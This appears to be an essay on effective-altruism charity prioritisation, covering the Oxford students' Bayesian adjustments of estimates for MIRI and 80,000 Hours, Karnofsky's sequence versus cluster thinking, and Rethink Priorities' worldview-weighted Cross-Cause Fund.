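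This happens because the formula pulls the result more strongly toward the prior when the variance is larger. Raising the upper end to 6 billion increases the median of this input from 1 billion to about 1.7 billion, but it also triples the variance of its logarithm. For an estimate far above the prior, the stronger pull can easily outweigh the higher median.

Dickens replied that a wider range should usually make a donor more sceptical, because it suggests that the estimate is more likely to be wrong, though the model perhaps exaggerated the effect. This is right if the range reflects how wrong the modeller may be, but not if it reflects how many people might really switch, since a real chance of a larger success is no reason to think less of the charity. A Guesstimate cell does not distinguish between the two, so the Oxford team's adjustment had the same weakness.

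The commenter also objected that, under a narrow prior, a donor's belief that a technology works can depend on how long humanity would otherwise survive, which has no bearing on whether it works. Suppose astronomers show that they can detect and deflect a dinosaur-killing asteroid for $100 million. If humanity has a long future, this would do so much good per dollar that a donor with a narrow prior would consider it almost impossible. If something else were about to wipe humanity out anyway, deflecting the asteroid would achieve less, and a donor with the same prior could believe the astronomers.

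The commenter recommended putting priors on the separate inputs. A modeller could judge a new research project by the success rates of past ones, and assess the size of the future separately. The commenter also recommended comparing charities' relative effects, because cash transfers affect the far future too, so much of the future's size cancels out of the comparison. The Oxford team would then have been sceptical about MIRI's chance of success without also penalising it for the number of people it might help, and MIRI would probably have ranked higher.

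Dickens accepted that the treatment of the far future was a serious problem and did not know how to solve it. Taking the raw figures literally seemed no better, since people have often overestimated how much good a project would do. For direct effects, Dickens still trusted the adjusted figures more than the raw ones, but had no idea whether the adjustment improved the far-future figures.

If a modeller fixes the distribution of effectiveness in advance, no evidence can show that it is wrong. But evidence that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, for instance, should raise the expected value of many actions. In a comment on Dickens's essay about priors, Carl Shulman had proposed a partial solution, which was to use several candidate distributions and change their weights as evidence comes in.

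Dickens agreed that this would give high estimates much more credence. He had considered a Pareto distribution as an alternative, which makes extreme values less rare than a lognormal does. With the Pareto prior he thought most reasonable, $1 for AI safety was worth $94 quadrillion for GiveDirectly, a result he found implausible. But even if a donor gives that prior a weight of 10% and the lognormal prior 90%, a simple weighted average of the two results is still about $9 quadrillion.

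The reader who had explained why MIRI lost in the Oxford comparison found the lognormal result just as hard to believe. This reader thought that someone who supported the Against Malaria Foundation, and then learned how many people might live in the future, should suspect they had been looking for the best charity in the wrong area. The team's prior allowed them to conclude instead that their original choice was right.

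## How far the calculation should decide

The four models led to the team's final decision, even though its leaders considered them extremely speculative. Team members and readers disagreed about whether such a calculation should have that much influence.

### Adding considerations and weighing them

Lagerros and Sittler thought the movement had plenty of considerations, such as "farmed animals are numerous and few donors help them", but spent too little effort weighing them. They thought one reason was that offering a new consideration is more original and involves fewer questionable judgement calls than weighing existing ones. They wanted Oxford students to spend less time repeating well-known arguments and more time stating what they believed and what would change their minds. Building an explicit model makes people state their beliefs, because they can't finish it without putting a number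 on every step.

Rethink Priorities later estimated that only 2% of the movement's prioritisation resources in 2025 went to comparing specific projects across causes. The figure fits the leaders' impression, although Rethink Priorities raises money for this work and comparing across causes is only one kind of weighing.

Max Dalton objected that weighing options usually decides only between two good ones. For instance, someone who first persuades donors that animals matter may achieve more than someone who ranks two good animal charities. Dalton held this view tentatively, and the project's leaders accept that reasonable people can disagree about it.

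The best reply to Dalton is the hundredfold gap between the four estimates. If the gap is real, choosing between respectable organisations matters a great deal. But the evidence for it comes from the models, so it will not persuade anyone who distrusts them.

### One long chain or many rough perspectives

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for adjusting estimates toward a prior, also wanted to limit what any single calculation can decide. His *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) contrasts two ways of reaching a decision. In *sequence thinking*, a donor breaks the decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever the guesses imply. In *cluster thinking*, the donor considers several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, notes which option each favours, and gives less weight to the less reliable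 perspectives.

In Karnofsky's example, Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does basic research that might help humanity colonize space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then reduces both estimates to account for doubts. A's estimate is cut by 50% because the evidence may be too optimistic, and by another 50% for doubts about the organisation's competence. B's is cut by 95% for its speculative inputs, 75% for doubts about competence, 80% because experts prefer A, and 95% because charities like A have better track records. This leaves A with a quarter of its original estimate and B with 1/8,000. B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which can easily happen when the inputs include the number of people who might live on other planets.

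A cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses A. The calculation favours B, but it gets little weight because it is so uncertain. The quality of the organisation, expert opinion and the track record are more reliable, and all three favour A. Making space colonization a thousand times more valuable would not change the decision, because a larger claim gets no extra weight unless it is also more certain.

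Karnofsky's limit holds however large the claim is, but a large enough raw estimate can overcome an adjustment like the Oxford team's if the estimate's stated spread stays the same.

Karnofsky worries mostly about errors that the modeller cannot see. For example, the economist Robin Hanson defended cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) with ten propositions, and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. Multiplying them gives a chance of between 0.1% and 11%. If the correct probability for just one proposition were one in 100,000, that chance would be at least 50,000 times too high.

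Good forecasters usually combine several models and distrust extreme results. If one component of a forecasting system differs from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the most likely cause is a coding error. Dickens's arithmetic mistake would have done less damage under this approach. Karnofsky also expects most of a donation's effects to come from things nobody has thought of, and believes expert opinion often predicts which conclusion the missing arguments will support.

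Cluster thinking also has drawbacks. It can give "A seems better run" the same weight as "B's goal is 200 billion times as important". Its users struggle to explain their weights, which makes the weights hard for others to criticise. It also favours conventional opinion. Karnofsky at first resisted the idea that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, but later regarded it as extremely important.

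Karnofsky therefore uses sequence thinking to find and discuss ideas, and cluster thinking to make the final choice. He even thinks the world needs additional sequence thinking more than additional cluster thinking. The Oxford leaders had a similar view of what is in short supply. Karnofsky thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analysis had probably helped more by raising new questions than by showing that some top charities were better than others.

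Judging how reliable each perspective is remains difficult. Karnofsky uses "reliable" to mean roughly how likely a conclusion is to survive more information and thought, but the donor has to guess that likelihood too. A donor who dislikes a conclusion can always call the argument for it uncertain. Karnofsky advises people who support the conclusion to research the uncertain inputs and look for independent arguments for it, but his advice includes no way to tell when they have done enough.

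### The growth of 80,000 Hours

The student who modelled 80,000 Hours saw a case for using cluster thinking alongside the model, especially for a young organisation. A commenter urged the students to do this and to assess the charity's potential for growth, which the commenter thought could easily outweigh everything else. The commenter doubted that any quantitative model of growth would be more believable than intuition, but wrote that an argument could be hard to quantify and still be the only one that matters.

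An invented example shows how growth could dominate the estimate. At £470 per plan change, £10,000 buys about 21. Suppose 80,000 Hours produces 1,000 plan changes a year, this number grows by 30% a year for ten years, and the gift brings all of that growth forward by one week. The gift then produces about 246 extra changes over the decade, or about 31 if growth is 10% a year. If the gift does not speed up growth, which is possible for a charity that has already met its funding targets, it produces no extra changes.

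The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows whether one week is the right figure. This supports the commenter's preference for judgement. Leaving growth out is no safer, since that treats it as zero. But under cluster thinking, growth would not override the model either. A hunch about a young charity's future is at least as uncertain as the students' calculation, so Karnofsky's limit would apply to both.

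A representative of 80,000 Hours listed other questions that the model had left out: whether the movement was shorter of talented people or of money, whether 80,000 Hours would keep growing quickly, how pressing a problem poor career choice was, how malaria nets compared with other causes, and whether the organisation had a good team and was well run. The representative also thought that several partly independent arguments justified the organisation's costs. This resembles cluster thinking, although any organisation can find several reasons why it should be funded. To use such questions in a ranking, the students would have had to ask similar ones about the other three charities.

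### What the leaders saw in their own team

The leaders argue for models partly from their experience of the team's discussions. They had encouraged members to name their cruxes, meaning the facts that would change their minds. Nearly everyone, often including the leaders, instead named general evidence on the subject or a decisive finding they never expected anyone to make. Asking members which model input they would change worked better, probably because the answer had to be specific.

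The calculation may also have countered members' tendency to defer to Sittler and their attachment to their own causes. A member who adopted his ranking would still have to choose inputs that produced it, and a shared model puts all the causes in the same comparison.

The team did its most useful work in the last few weeks, after it began modelling. Lagerros and Sittler therefore recommend modelling from the first day, and think a month of regular meetings or a week-long retreat would be long enough.

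This evidence is weak because it comes from one group, its leaders assessed their own project, and only three members answered the survey. Other things also changed around the time the modelling began: the deadline was closer, some members had left, and the leaders had replaced the open search with a shortlist. The models may therefore explain only part of the improvement. The leaders also recommend a smaller and more experienced team, so a group that followed all their advice and did well would not know which part had helped.

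### Eight hundred hours for £10,000

Sittler estimated that he spent about 700 hours on the project, 500 of them focused, and Lagerros estimated 100. One reader thought it "somewhat crazy" to spend 800 hours allocating £10,000. The reader argued that the two could have taken minimum-wage jobs, earned more than £10,000, and given the combined sum to almost any effective charity. After another reader questioned the arithmetic, the first reader lowered the estimate to £6,000 (800 × £7.50), but thought the leaders could easily have found work at £12.50 an hour and so earned £10,000.

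A former team member agreed that the grant was too small for the effort and noted that the 800-hour figure left out everyone else's work. But they denied that almost any charity would do, because the estimates differed a hundredfold. On the corrected figures, the research is worthwhile if the chosen charity does more than 1.6 times as much good per pound as the one that would otherwise have received £16,000.

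The alternative to the grant was whatever the Centre for Effective Altruism would otherwise have done with its money. A charity picked at random would probably have been easier to improve on. The project's leaders thought only that the grant was unlikely to be several times less cost-effective than the Centre's alternative, so there is little reason to believe that the research made the £10,000 do much more good.

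Another reader replied that the critic had misunderstood the project's purpose, since most of its goals were to train people and strengthen the local community. But the project's two leaders were disappointed with those results too. No more than ten people attended the announcement of the decision. The leaders guessed that between a quarter and three quarters of the project's value came from what they themselves had learned. Sittler suspected, with low confidence, that running the project had done slightly less good than not running it would have.

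Some readers thought this too harsh, because a project can be worth trying even if it turns out badly. One had hoped for a more radical choice than 80,000 Hours, and suggested that future projects exclude charities the movement already favoured. Modelling could not have led to a more radical choice, because the project's leaders had already picked the shortlist by judgement.

### How Rethink Priorities uses a model

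Rethink Priorities released a Monte Carlo model in 2023 that compared work on health, animals and existential risk in DALYs averted per $1,000. Rethink Priorities told users that the model could influence their beliefs but should not determine them. If users allowed for a long future, the averages for existential-risk work swung between positive and negative even with 150,000 draws. A correlation missing from the model could also reverse its conclusions. For example, if projects were more likely to backfire in scenarios where humanity spreads quickly through space, their expected value might be massively negative.

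In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a newer model to divide them among other funds. Rethink Priorities argues that donors without a model still rely on values and estimates, but cannot apply them consistently or let anyone else check them.

The Oxford students gave each charity one estimate, based on one set of values. The fund's model uses 14 *worldviews*, each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and concern for the future. Rethink Priorities gives a year of human disability a weight of 1, and the value of averting a year of suffering for each kind of animal then depends on the worldview. The model's eight attitudes to risk range from maximising expected value to giving extra weight to avoiding harm.

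The researchers also have to choose how to combine the worldviews, and this choice can change which charities get the money. Suppose a donor has 70% confidence in a worldview that ignores the far future, under which a health fund scores 10 and a fund for preventing catastrophes scores 1. The donor has 30% confidence in a longtermist worldview, under which the health fund still scores 10 but the catastrophe fund scores 1,000,000. If the donor averages the scores, weighted by confidence, the health fund scores 10 and the catastrophe fund about 300,000, so the catastrophe fund gets all the money. If each worldview instead controls a share of the budget equal to the donor's confidence in it, the health fund gets 70% and the catastrophe fund 30%.

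Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* explains that nobody has found a universally accepted way to combine moral views. For the fund, the researchers take a weighted average of the results of nine methods. An earlier tool, introduced in the organisation's *Moral Parliament Tool*, treats worldviews as delegates who decide how to divide the money, and lets users choose the procedure the delegates follow.

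Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, give no weight to effects more than 100 years away. This helps prevent enormous estimates of far-future effects from determining the whole budget. Karnofsky's limit on uncertain perspectives has a similar effect, but the fund publishes its weights.

Dividing the money also suits a fund planning for a $200 million budget, because each recipient's best opportunities eventually run out. The Oxford students had only £10,000, so they had little need to divide it for that reason.

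### Who sets the inputs

One reader doubted that as much as 46% of the fund's money should go to animal welfare when AI might soon make current projects irrelevant. The model allows for this by cutting the cost-effectiveness of work outside AI by 40%. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, chose that figure by judgement after informally asking several people. He said that even a 90% cut would not substantially change animal welfare's share.

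Donors cannot easily run such a check on a private judgement. But the result is hard to understand, since most people would expect such a large cut to move a lot of money. Davis attributes the result to interactions between attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and the ways of combining worldviews.

Nick Laing, another commenter, thought the research team leaned toward animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and that none of its members had a special interest in global health. Laing argued that this mattered because the work involved perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. Davis replied that Laing had not identified the main contributors and that the project's leader had started out in global health research. People from all three fields had complained that the team favoured the other two. Davis thought no organisation in the movement was unbiased, and asked critics to point to specific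 inputs that were wrong.

That request is reasonable if one number is badly wrong, but it is less useful for finding errors that all go in the same direction. If ten numbers that are multiplied together are each 20% too high, none looks unreasonable, but their product is about six times what it should be. Comparing the model with one from an independent team could reveal such a bias, but Laing knew of no other group doing this work.

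Vasco Grilo criticised a specific input in the fund's public quiz. The lowest option that gives animals any weight sets a shrimp's capacity for welfare, adjusted for the chance that it is sentient, at 0.1% of a human's. A weight proportional to neuron count would be a thousand times smaller. Rethink Priorities replied that it had simplified the quiz for ordinary users, and that people with detailed views could enter their own weights in the advanced version.

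Grilo also argued that campaigns to free hens from cages change how much land farmers use. Grilo estimated that this change affects the welfare of soil ants and termites much more than the campaigns improve that of hens, and that it could be good or bad for the insects. Rethink Priorities leaves these effects out because it has no consistent way to model side effects across all projects.

Grilo pointed out that the model does include effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain. Rethink Priorities answered that researchers already have frameworks for modelling existential risk, and at least tend to agree that reducing it is good. The modellers faced the same problem with soil insects as the students had with the growth of 80,000 Hours. Each could outweigh everything else in its model, and someone had to judge whether to include it.
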